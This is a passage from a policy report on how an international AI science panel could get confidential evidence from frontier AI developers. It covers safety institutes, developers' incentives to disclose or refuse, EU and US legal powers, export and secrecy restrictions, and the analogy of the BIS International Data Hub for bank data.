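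The objection that institutes serve their own governments is harder to answer. CAISI's agreements are partly meant to give the US government a clear view of "the state of international AI competition". An institute with that task has reason to publicise flaws in Chinese models and keep quiet about flaws in American ones. As a check, the panel could send the same question to two institutes and collect their answers before the institutes discussed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. That is plausible for its scientists' judgments, but the events of September showed that Britain's access still depends on the US government.

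The two institutes' published agreements also cover only Western developers. A panel that relied on them would have inside knowledge of some American models but would know Chinese models mostly from what anyone can download. It would also need an arrangement with a Chinese institution, or it would have to state the imbalance whenever it compared the two countries.

Countries without an institute can also complain that they would depend on evidence a few other governments had selected. Most countries are in this position, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides the UK, and the UN has 193 members. A panel could reduce the inequality because its report goes to everyone, and it could nominate scientists from countries without institutes to work alongside the British testers. The UK government's 2023 paper already suggested a geographically diverse group of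 experts to help with risk assessment and with attempts to break safeguards. The developer and the British government would presumably still want to vet the nominees, and another American directive against foreign nationals could exclude them.

Security is the strongest argument for using the institutes. If the panel sends a question and receives a short answer, the model and the transcripts stay where they are, and there is no new copy to steal. The institutes can be breached too, but a panel that built its own testing centre would have to solve the same security problems from the beginning, with less money and experience.

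## Why would developers agree or refuse?

Frontier developers already show some unpublished evidence to outsiders. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. It named the US and UK AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its testers. An international panel has less to offer a developer in return, because it mainly writes a report for governments, whereas testers find faults that the company can fix before launch.

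### What a developer could gain

Outsiders discount what a company reports about its own product, and some executives admit that outsiders have reason to. Anthropic's descriptions of its models and risks run to hundreds of pages, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this admission in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* because a report can be long and still incomplete. OpenAI invites outside testing for a similar reason. It writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that these tests help validate its safety claims, and it hopes they will foster trust.

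A UN panel could give a developer credibility that a hired assessor can't. A health ministry in Brazil or Indonesia might give more weight to scientists from 20 countries than to an American nonprofit with personal ties to the developer.

Scientific credibility seems to matter to at least one Chinese developer too. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model after peer review, and the company added details about training data and safety in response to the reviewers. Those additions revealed far less than opening its test files would have, and no Chinese developer appears to have given an outside assessor anything like METR's access to Anthropic.

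Developers that cooperate also gain some influence over the assessment. The four companies in METR's early 2026 pilot approved which of their unpublished information could appear in the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and after they commented, METR made minor edits for accuracy or added information. A company that stayed out would not have had this chance to explain a misleading number.

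Developers' influence can go beyond corrections. METR acknowledged that its reliance on good relationships with companies affected some of its judgments. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These omissions sound reasonable, but a panel that depended on the same few companies every year would face the same pressure.

Cooperation may also help a developer avoid stricter rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord left open making these steps law later.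 For now the US will stick to self-regulation, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

A company may accept an auditor of its own choosing to avoid having an inspector imposed on it. This motive is an inference, since few companies would announce it, and it fits Anthropic poorly, because Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. However, a company that already pays for outside scrutiny benefits if the law makes its competitors pay too.

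Competitors matter because scrutiny takes time. If two biologists spend two months questioning a developer, a rival that let nobody in could launch first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Rivalry led Sam Altman to promise within hours that OpenAI would follow. The pilots OpenAI announced two months later, in November, were weaker than what Altman had pledged. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

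### What a developer could lose

Trade secrets are the best-documented reason for withholding information. Anthropic described the deletions it required in METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The explanation is plausible, because METR was studying how the company does its research. A panel studying whether AI could help novices make biological weapons needs much less of that information, because transcripts of a biology test show what the model can explain but little about how Anthropic trained it.

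A developer's lawyers would also worry that a court could order disclosure of the panel's notes in a lawsuit. In 2025 OpenAI fought a court order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and other publishers, which were suing it over copyright. If the panel's notes recorded that a developer knew in March that its model gave novices substantial help, and someone used the model in an attack in May, the victims' lawyers would want those notes.

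A US court can order a company to produce its test transcripts whether or not a panel has read them. The panel adds legal risk mainly by creating new documents, such as its written questions and the company's answers. Showing legal advice to outsiders can also weaken a company's right to keep that advice out of court, which helps explain why Anthropic excludes legal advice from METR's access.

Developers have offered less public evidence about securities law, so this argument is based on how the law works. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company are all publicly traded. A test result that delays an important model could move its developer's share price, so anyone who reads the result early could profit by trading illegally. A duty of confidentiality and a ban on trading would address most of this risk. A company that tells investors its safeguards work well while its own records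 suggest otherwise would be harder to reassure, because shareholders could sue if the panel reported the discrepancy.

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals and some exchanges of sensitive information. Amodei describes some forms of coordination between companies as "legally challenging" and in need of government support, but he was writing about common limits on the pace of AI progress, which raise a much clearer legal problem than giving documents to scientists. A panel that deals with each developer separately should run little legal risk. A panel that brings several developers together to discuss their unreleased models might need legal advice first.

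Developers restrict access over security concerns, which leaves evaluators without the information they need for effective assessments, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The project consulted 39 experts, including people from frontier developers. Google supported it, which suggests that the company takes the problem seriously and wants a solution. The attacks on METR's own systems in 2026 also give developers a legitimate reason to raise security with a panel.

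A developer may also refuse because the evidence could embarrass it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR reached these conclusions after Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data, under terms that allowed METR to publish the criticism.

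OpenAI's conduct in October is harder to interpret. It fired three safety researchers who had reportedly been involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and of a "significant breach of trust". The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026) and accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

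It isn't clear from the public record who is right. OpenAI may have been protecting legitimate secrets rather than hiding anything embarrassing. Either way, its remaining staff have a reason to be cautious with outsiders, and a panel's biologists would need frank answers from them.

### What business groups wanted from the UN panel

The International Chamber of Commerce, a global business organisation, commented on an early draft of the UN panel's terms. It wanted the text to make clear that the panel "does not conduct new research" but distils existing knowledge. It proposed that the panel collate information from bodies such as the OECD and the safety institutes. It also called intellectual property rights "crucial" to discussions of risk and impact.

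The ICC wanted scientists from the private sector on the panel because much AI expertise is there. It asked for working groups with equitable representation from all sectors, and it welcomed disclosure of members' interests. So it sought influence over the assessment but offered no unpublished evidence in return.

The ICC represents businesses of every kind, so frontier developers may not share all its views. Its position would still leave room for limited confidential access, because a panel that receives results from a safety institute or reads an existing test file is not doing new research. The ICC would have more reason to object if the panel ran its own experiments on a developer's model.

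### Why silence can be costly

A simple model shows how much pressure a panel's right to report refusals could put on developers. Suppose the panel asks five developers for their test files on novices and biological weapons. Each firm's model has a true risk score from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous). Each firm knows its own score and wants readers of the panel's report to assign it the lowest score possible. Those readers know only that the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and they assume that any firm still refusing has the average score of all the firms still refusing.

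If disclosure is free, the firms respond like this:

| Round | Firms still silent | Score readers assign to each | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Firms 1 and 2 disclose, because their true scores are better than 3 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | Firm 3 discloses and improves its score by 1 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | Firm 4 discloses and improves its score by 0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | Firm 5 gains nothing by disclosing and stays silent |

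Economists call this unravelling. Each time a safer firm discloses its score, readers think worse of the firms that are still silent, which gives the safest of them a reason to disclose too. Eventually only the least safe firm stays silent, and readers can infer its score.

Now suppose that disclosure costs a firm as much as a public score 1.2 points worse would. The cost might consist of staff time, legal risk and the chance of losing a secret. A firm will disclose only if its score improves by more than 1.2:

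| Round | Firms still silent | Score readers assign to each | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Firm 1 would gain 2 and discloses. Firm 2 would gain only 1 and waits |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | Firm 2 would now gain 1.5 and discloses. Firm 3 would gain only 0.5 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | Firm 3 would gain only 1, so it stays silent, and so do firms 4 and 5 |

The panel would get the files it needs least, those of the two safest models. Readers would give all three silent firms a score of 4, which would be unfair to firm 3 and generous to firm 5.

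The argument assumes that readers know which firms the panel asked. METR's pilot did not meet this condition, because any company could have left silently before approving the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then dropped out, the public would not have known to hold its silence against it. The argument also assumes that every firm has run the test. A firm that expects a bad score could skip the test and truthfully tell the panel that it has no results.

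Public ratings of developers give mixed evidence on how strong this pressure is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The paper cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators, but it also found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time.

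But a bad mark does not always lead to disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a public rating of developers, gave OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquired training data for o3 and o4-mini. The company had named only broad sources, such as public information, partners and users. Presumably it valued keeping the details private more than getting a better mark.

### What anonymous results would change

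Developers might be more willing to take part if the panel left their names out, but a firm that cares mainly about its reputation would not. Suppose firm 1 opens its file, and the panel reports that one unnamed firm has a score of 1. Readers already knew that one firm had this score and can't tell which one it is, so they still assign a 3 to each of the five firms. Firm 1 has given up 1.2 points and received no public credit.

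Firm 1 could announce its own result. Readers would then have to trust the company's word again, unless the panel confirmed it.

METR chose terms in between for its pilot, naming the four participants but letting them anonymise unpublished information and trying not to invite comparisons between them. If all five firms joined a panel's exercise on such terms and the panel published only their average score, readers would assign a 3 to each. Firm 5 would look two points safer than it was, and firm 1 two points more dangerous. Such terms are attractive to a company with something to hide, and they may have made it easier for the four competitors in METR's pilot to join.

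Anonymity can therefore give a panel evidence that companies would never provide under their own names. The panel might let each firm choose, so that safe firms could be named in the results and the others could stay anonymous. But a firm that has already given the panel access can add its name with almost no extra effort, so the process in the free-disclosure table would start again. Once firms 1 and 2 had chosen to be named, readers would know that the anonymous firms were 3, 4 and 5. Firms 4 and 5 could anticipate this and refuse to take part. The panel probably has to decide in advance whether to compare companies or describe the industry as a whole, and it should tell the companies which it has chosen.

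### Changing the calculation

The simplest remedy is to publish the name of every developer the panel asked, with a list of what each one provided. Developers could then no longer refuse or withdraw unnoticed. The list needs some detail, because the label "participant" alone would give the same credit to a company that handed over 100 pages of transcripts and one that sent a two-page summary. The main objection is that a named company may stop cooperating. METR's caution about comparisons shows how much even an experienced assessor fears this, and the UN panel would have no long relationship with the companies to rely on. I expect naming to work best on companies that care about their standing with foreign governments and on those that are already fairly safe.

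With simultaneous commitments, each developer would sign an agreement that took effect only once, say, four of the five had signed. No firm would then lose time to rivals that had let nobody in. If the fear of losing time accounted for 0.4 of the 1.2 points, the drawback of disclosing would fall to 0.8. Firm 3 would then also disclose, because its benefit of 1 point would exceed the drawback. Firm 4 would benefit by only 0.5 and stay silent.

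The White House accord shows that six competitors can commit on the same day. They have since set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring external auditors and dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). But the auditors will report to the companies' own boards, and the accord gives an international panel nothing. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies that police each other may also settle on a low common standard. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about developers that measure their own risks relative to competitors'.

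All six signatories are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord offers no assurance about Chinese rivals. Some people in the industry support going further. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies signed a call for an international framework that could deliberately slow development (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*), though this does not commit their employers to give access to any files.

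Limits on what plaintiffs can use in court would reduce the legal risk to developers of giving a panel access. In the United States, lawyers suing for damages after a plane crash may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's official findings on the cause, although they can use facts that its investigators gathered. A similar rule could keep the panel's notes and judgments out of court while leaving the developer's original transcripts available to victims. Even this rule could deprive an injured person of the clearest explanation of what went wrong. A rule that also covered the developer's documents would be much worse, because a developer could shield its most damaging ones by sending them to the panel. The panel couldn't grant either protection by contract, since a private agreement does not bind a court. Legislators would have to act in each country where plaintiffs might sue.

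Governments could also make access a condition of their contracts, so that a developer that refused the panel could not sell to them. If losing those sales were as bad for a firm as losing 1 point, firms 3 and 4 would disclose as well. If it were worse than losing 1.2 points, even firm 5 would disclose.

This is the only one of the four remedies that could reach the most dangerous model in the example, but it depends on the buyer. The United States is the obvious buyer to impose the condition, but it voted against the UN panel. A government that relies on a model for defence or public services may also hesitate to give it up over a missing test file. Smaller countries could adopt the same condition together, and a developer might comply to keep several markets. It might equally decide that their contracts were worth less than its secrets, leaving their civil servants without the model.

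## Can the law require access, and can it forbid it?

A government with the right legal powers can override a developer's refusal to give a panel access. A power to obtain evidence lets an authority demand documents, such as the file from a test of whether a model helps novices make biological weapons. A power to test lets the authority run its own tests on the model. A legal gateway lets it pass confidential information to a named outside body. Lawmakers can grant any of these without the others. An international panel has no powers of its own, so it would need a gateway to receive what an authority obtains.

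| Law | Can an authority demand evidence? | Can it test a model? | Can it give an international panel confidential results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No, it can share them only with other countries' regulators |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Yes, platform data for vetted researchers | No | No, but the researchers must publish their findings |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, incident reports and some risk summaries | No | No |
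| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, similar reports from January 2027 | No | No |
| UK law | No power specific to frontier models | No, developers volunteer | Only if the agreement behind a test allows it |

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to *Article 91*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the Commission may demand the documentation developers must keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance. According to *Article 92*, in the same guide, the Commission's AI Office may test a model if the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July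 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change either article.

The Commission could use these powers only from 2 August 2026, with an evaluation unit of 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories objected that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations. The Commission does not appear to have tested a model under Article 92 yet.

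The European Commission can ask for far more access than any assessor has negotiated. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the detailed rules. Access may cover source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, and may include everything the developer's own employees can use. Evaluators may also inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL3, the highest of their three access levels. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging so that the developer can't learn the evaluators' questions.

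The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. A developer can object to an expert in writing but has no veto, whereas OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This would not automatically exclude METR or Apollo Research, but both would have to explain their contracts with developers.

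It is less clear whether these powers cover an unreleased model. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But the July rules let the Commission order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market, so the Commission evidently expects to act before some releases. A developer that used a model only in its own California offices would have a stronger argument that the Act does not apply.

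### The EU's own scientific panel

The EU also has a scientific panel, with 60 members and a legal way to obtain companies' unpublished information. It is only an analogy for an international panel, because it exists to support enforcement of EU law and at least four-fifths of its members must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lays down how the panel obtains information. If it took up the question about novices, the request would go through these steps:

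1. The Commission consults the panel's chair and appoints a member to lead the work, called the rapporteur, with up to two contributors.
2. The rapporteur writes a request for the test file, explaining why the work is impossible without it and why a smaller request would not do. At least 20 of the 60 members must authorise the request.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request. It takes trade secrets into account and must give reasons for a refusal.
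4. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission demands the file from the developer under Article 91.
5. The rapporteur promises to use the file only for the stated purpose and describes how the group will protect it. The AI Office can still withhold the file if it foresees a security problem.
6. The rapporteur and contributors read the file through a secure system. The other members do not see it.

The panel can't order a test of the model, but a majority of its members can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning of a systemic risk. The alert may lead the AI Office to test the model, in which case the Commission may appoint panel members as testers without an open call for candidates.

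Panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it. The public can read their names, CVs and declarations of interests, which addresses the main complaint that Tucker and colleagues made about the UN panel. The panel's opinions are also public, except where they would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague enough to cover a finding that is merely inconvenient for European governments.

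### Could an international panel receive the results?

Under Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, the Commission and EU countries may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if they have an arrangement guaranteeing adequate secrecy. The UN panel doesn't qualify, because it is not a regulator and does not belong to a country. The International AI Safety Report doesn't qualify either. On a plain reading, the clause also excludes the UK's AI Security Institute and probably its American counterpart, since neither is a regulator, so the EU could not send a confidential file to a panel through them.

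Article 78 also allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their own work under the Act, so the Commission couldn't collect a test file just to share it with the UN. Authorities must delete the data once they no longer need it, so there might be nothing left to share with a panel that asked a year later.

Overlapping membership would not help much. Up to 12 of the EU panel's members can come from outside Europe, and a biologist could sit on both that panel and the UN's. But she would have to keep secret everything she read as an EU expert, and her UN colleagues would have no right to hear about it.

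Article 78's protection of trade secrets is subject to the public-interest limits in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (Margoni and King, 2026). The directive protects people who reveal a trade secret to expose wrongdoing, for example. This might help a whistleblower in court, but it is a poor basis for sending confidential files to an international panel every year.

Companies may also claim secrecy for more than they should, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) treats this as a real obstacle to enforcing the Act. In proceedings that could end in a fine, the July rules let the Commission make a company justify its claim for each document. The Commission can set the claim aside if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but must first give the company a week to object and at least another week's notice. A similar rule would help an international panel, but this one applies only to the Commission's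 proceedings.

For now, an international panel could cite whatever the EU publishes. The EU's scientific panel could examine how much a model helps novices and publish an opinion giving its conclusion and degree of confidence but no laboratory details. The UN panel could then use the opinion like any other public source, without a new law, but it would have no say over which question the EU panel examined, what evidence it used or when it published.

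### How the EU vets researchers who want platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives independent researchers access to unpublished data from the largest platforms and search engines. The data concerns matters such as recommendations and content moderation, so this too is an analogy for access to AI developers' data and models. According to the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), researchers previously depended on companies' voluntary schemes, which limited what they could study. International AI panels now depend on developers' voluntary cooperation in much the same way.

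*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Platforms publish catalogues of the data they hold, and researchers may also ask for data that the catalogues leave out. An AI panel would benefit from a similar catalogue of safety tests.

Researchers apply through an online portal to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base checks that the researchers work for a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must disclose who funds the project and how much each funder gives, and show that they need the data they have requested. They must also commit to publishing their results, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access* by HAKOM, the Croatian regulator.

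The regulator then decides how the researchers will get access. For sensitive data, it can require a secure environment, run by the platform or a third party, where researchers analyse the data without receiving a copy. The platform may not restrict the researchers' analytical tools unless the regulator's terms allow it. A developer might try to impose such restrictions in a data room for AI evidence.

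A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Commercial considerations can justify stricter safeguards, but they are not "a ground to automatically refuse access". The platform can also ask for time-limited mediation, but the regulator makes the final decision.

The procedure has started slowly. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is an account by researchers who applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, for failing five of seven criteria. Among other problems, it gave too little detail about the team's independence from commercial interests and too little proof of security, even though two of the researchers had taken part in a pilot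 of the access process.

One rejection is weak evidence of the overall success rate. But according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), regulators were still meeting platforms on 19 May 2026 to help launch the first requests. A similar wait would be too long for a panel that wanted evidence about a model before its release. The panel could save time by having its readers vetted once a year. The authority would then only need to decide on the documents when a new model appeared.

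### What American states collect in confidence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. These submissions are exempt from the state's public-records law.

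The office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 it must also publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, which a panel could cite. But a test of whether a model helps novices is about what customers might do with the model, so the result need not appear in a summary about internal use.

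New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is largely modeled on California's law. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law names an international body as a recipient of confidential reports.

Other American laws rely on private auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists an Illinois law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A federal bill introduced in July would require an assessment every six months by a licensed organisation. California's SB 813 sets up a system for approving auditors but does not require any company to hire one. These laws could produce better evidence, but a panel would need a gateway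 to see the parts that auditors keep confidential.

### Britain's missing powers

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to demand access to models among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or the disclosure of incidents. It also does not settle what happens when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

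The committee acknowledged that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could still make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the EU does. But Britain's market is far smaller than the EU's, and a developer that objected to the condition might launch late there or not at all.

Compulsion could also make developers less open with the AI Security Institute, if they feared that a regulator would punish them for what they told the institute. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie proposes keeping the institute and a new regulator separate, with strict limits on what they share. That seems sensible for domestic enforcement, but any gateway to an international panel would then have to specify which of the two could send evidence, because the regulator might hold documents while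 the institute held the test results.

New powers do not look imminent. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called in September for immediate government action. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that prime minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. The Commons committee is collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. A convention could include a legal gateway for sending confidential material to an international panel, but a statement of principles would create no legal right to send it.

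### Laws that can block sharing

Even a willing developer may need a government's permission. Under American export rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreigner counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. The controls cover unpublished technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens. A developer could therefore need a licence before showing a Brazilian biologist a transcript in which a model corrects a step in growing one of these pathogens. A statement that the model gave novices substantial help, without the laboratory details, should be much easier to share. The American government can also act more broadly, as it did in June with its order against foreign users of Anthropic's models.

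If the European Commission demanded a model's weights and the United States banned their export, the developer might have to break American or European law, or withdraw from the European market. It could offer to let European staff run tests on a computer in the United States, but even that might count as an export if they could extract controlled information.

Classification is stricter still, because a panel's members can't read a classified result without authorisation from the government that classified it, even if the developer wants to share it. The United States treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment it is created, even by a private person, so a model's answers to nuclear questions could be classified before any official has read them. American law has no equivalent rule for biology, so a biological test based entirely on open literature is more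 likely to reach a panel than one that uses secret intelligence.

Trade-secret law is a smaller obstacle if the developer agrees, because the owner of a secret can share it under a contract. The law matters more when someone other than the developer holds the information. An American official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, so CAISI's staff couldn't simply forward a developer's test report to a panel. Federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an American official to report a suspected crime, but it doesn't list international panels among the recipients.

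Chinese developers also face restrictions. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A science panel is neither, but a company must also pass a government security assessment before exporting "important data", which includes data that could endanger national security or public health if leaked. Since 2024, companies have had to treat data as important only if the authorities have notified them or published a designation, which makes ordinary test results easier to share. The authorities could still designate the results of biological tests as important.

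The state-secrets law is harder to plan for, because a developer may not know in advance whether officials will consider a document secret. China also restricts exports of some AI technologies. A Chinese developer would probably want written approval before showing a test file to the panel, so the panel might have to negotiate with the Chinese government as well as the company. If the panel obtained such approval from only one of the two leading AI powers, it would have much better evidence about that country's models than about the other's.

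### What a usable gateway would contain

Financial regulators already pass confidential information across borders through legal gateways. One for AI evidence would need at least these elements:

- **A named recipient.** The law should name the panel, or give a minister the power to name it. The EU could add designated international scientific bodies to the clause in Article 78 that now covers only regulators. The gateway should also limit access to a few vetted readers.
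- **A purpose limit.** The readers could use the file to assess a stated risk and for nothing else. They could not give it to a prosecutor, a procurement office or a rival developer, and would have to return or delete it when the work ended. The law should also count the panel's assessment as a valid reason for an authority to keep the file, or the deletion rule might defeat the gateway.
- **Equivalent secrecy.** The readers would need duties as strict as those of the officials who sent the file, with a realistic penalty for a breach. A government might also ask the Secretary-General to agree in advance when the UN would waive its experts' immunity. Domestic law could undermine a reader's promise. China's National Intelligence Law, for example, obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work.
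- **Immunity from court disclosure.** The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges already protects the organisation's archives from seizure. It would not protect a copy of the panel's notes in a developer's office or a national agency. The gateway should keep those copies out of lawsuits and public-records requests, while leaving the developer's original documents available to a court.
- **A right to publish conclusions.** The authority that sent the file could remove trade secrets and dangerous details before a fixed deadline. It could not block a general conclusion, such as that a model gave novices substantial help, or stop the panel from reporting that it had removed something.

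Governments would probably object most to the right to publish, because it would let a foreign or international body announce bad news about a national champion.

The EU could act first, since it already has the power to obtain evidence and test models. The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the AI Act to let the Commission share what it collects with the panel. They changed the Act in 2026 within about eight months of the Commission's proposal. The Commission could then share only what it had collected for its own purposes, unless the amendment also let it make requests on the panel's behalf. American export rules could still cover an American developer's technical files after they reached Brussels, so sending them to some of the panel's readers might require a second permission from the US government.

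## What can be learned from how financial regulators share bank data?

Bank supervisors hold closely guarded information about individual banks, such as how much one bank has lent to another and which funders could withdraw their money at short notice. Since 2013, authorities in several countries have pooled part of this information in the International Data Hub. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Switzerland owned by central banks, hosts the hub. The hub is a rare case of governments regularly sharing individual companies' confidential data across borders, though it is only an analogy for an AI panel because it serves supervisors rather than scientists.

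### Why supervisors share secrets

Suppose an insurer has $6 billion to pay claims, and banks in New York, London and Tokyo have each bought $4 billion of cover from it. Each bank's supervisor sees an insurer that can pay. But together the banks could claim $12 billion, twice what the insurer has. No supervisor can see this from its own files, and if the insurer fails, all three banks lose their protection at the same time.

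In *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*, Hsu (2023), then a senior US bank supervisor, described a trade that was popular with large banks in the mid-2000s, before the financial crisis. A bank bought highly rated securities that paid, say, 0.25%, insured them for 0.15% and kept the difference, apparently without risk. A few specialist insurers sold most of this insurance. Staff at two US agencies noticed the trade at about the same time, compared notes and made a table with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer. Hsu, who worked at one of the agencies, called the totals "eye-opening".

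In 2008 supervisors rushed to find out which banks were exposed to the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, but each supervisor knew only about its own banks. A group of senior supervisors from several countries began collecting each bank's 20 largest exposures to other banks, other financial firms and non-financial companies. The hub took over this work in 2013.

### How the International Data Hub works

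According to Hsu, the hub held data on 30 banks from 11 jurisdictions in October 2023. Twenty-five of the banks were "global systemically important banks", whose failure could damage the world's financial system, and the other five were important mainly in their own countries.

Some globally important banks are missing from the hub. Tissot and Bese Goksu, who worked at the BIS and the IMF, explained in *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects* that these banks were based outside the participating jurisdictions, but did not name them. The official list at the time of Hsu's speech had 30 globally important banks, including four Chinese banks and Credit Suisse, which UBS had bought that June. The number of banks in the hub is therefore consistent with it covering every bank on the list except the Chinese ones. This is only an inference, but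 it matters for AI because many of the leading developers are based in China.

The hub collects three main kinds of data, which Oung (2013) set out in *Overview of data on G-SIFIs* and Tracy (2016) in *FSB Working Group on Data Gaps Implementation*:

- each bank's 50 largest credit exposures to named firms, which banks initially reported weekly or monthly with a delay of only three days
- its largest sources of funding
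- its balance sheet, broken down by country, sector, currency, maturity and type of financial instrument.

A bank sends its figures to its home authority, which checks them and passes them to the hub. The hub's staff check them again, combine them and write reports. Access depends on how much detail the material contains:

| Material | Who can receive it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data from another country's banks | A participating authority | A request and the home authority's prior consent |
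| Standard reports that name banks | Designated staff at participating authorities | Use only for purposes such as supervision and monitoring the financial system |
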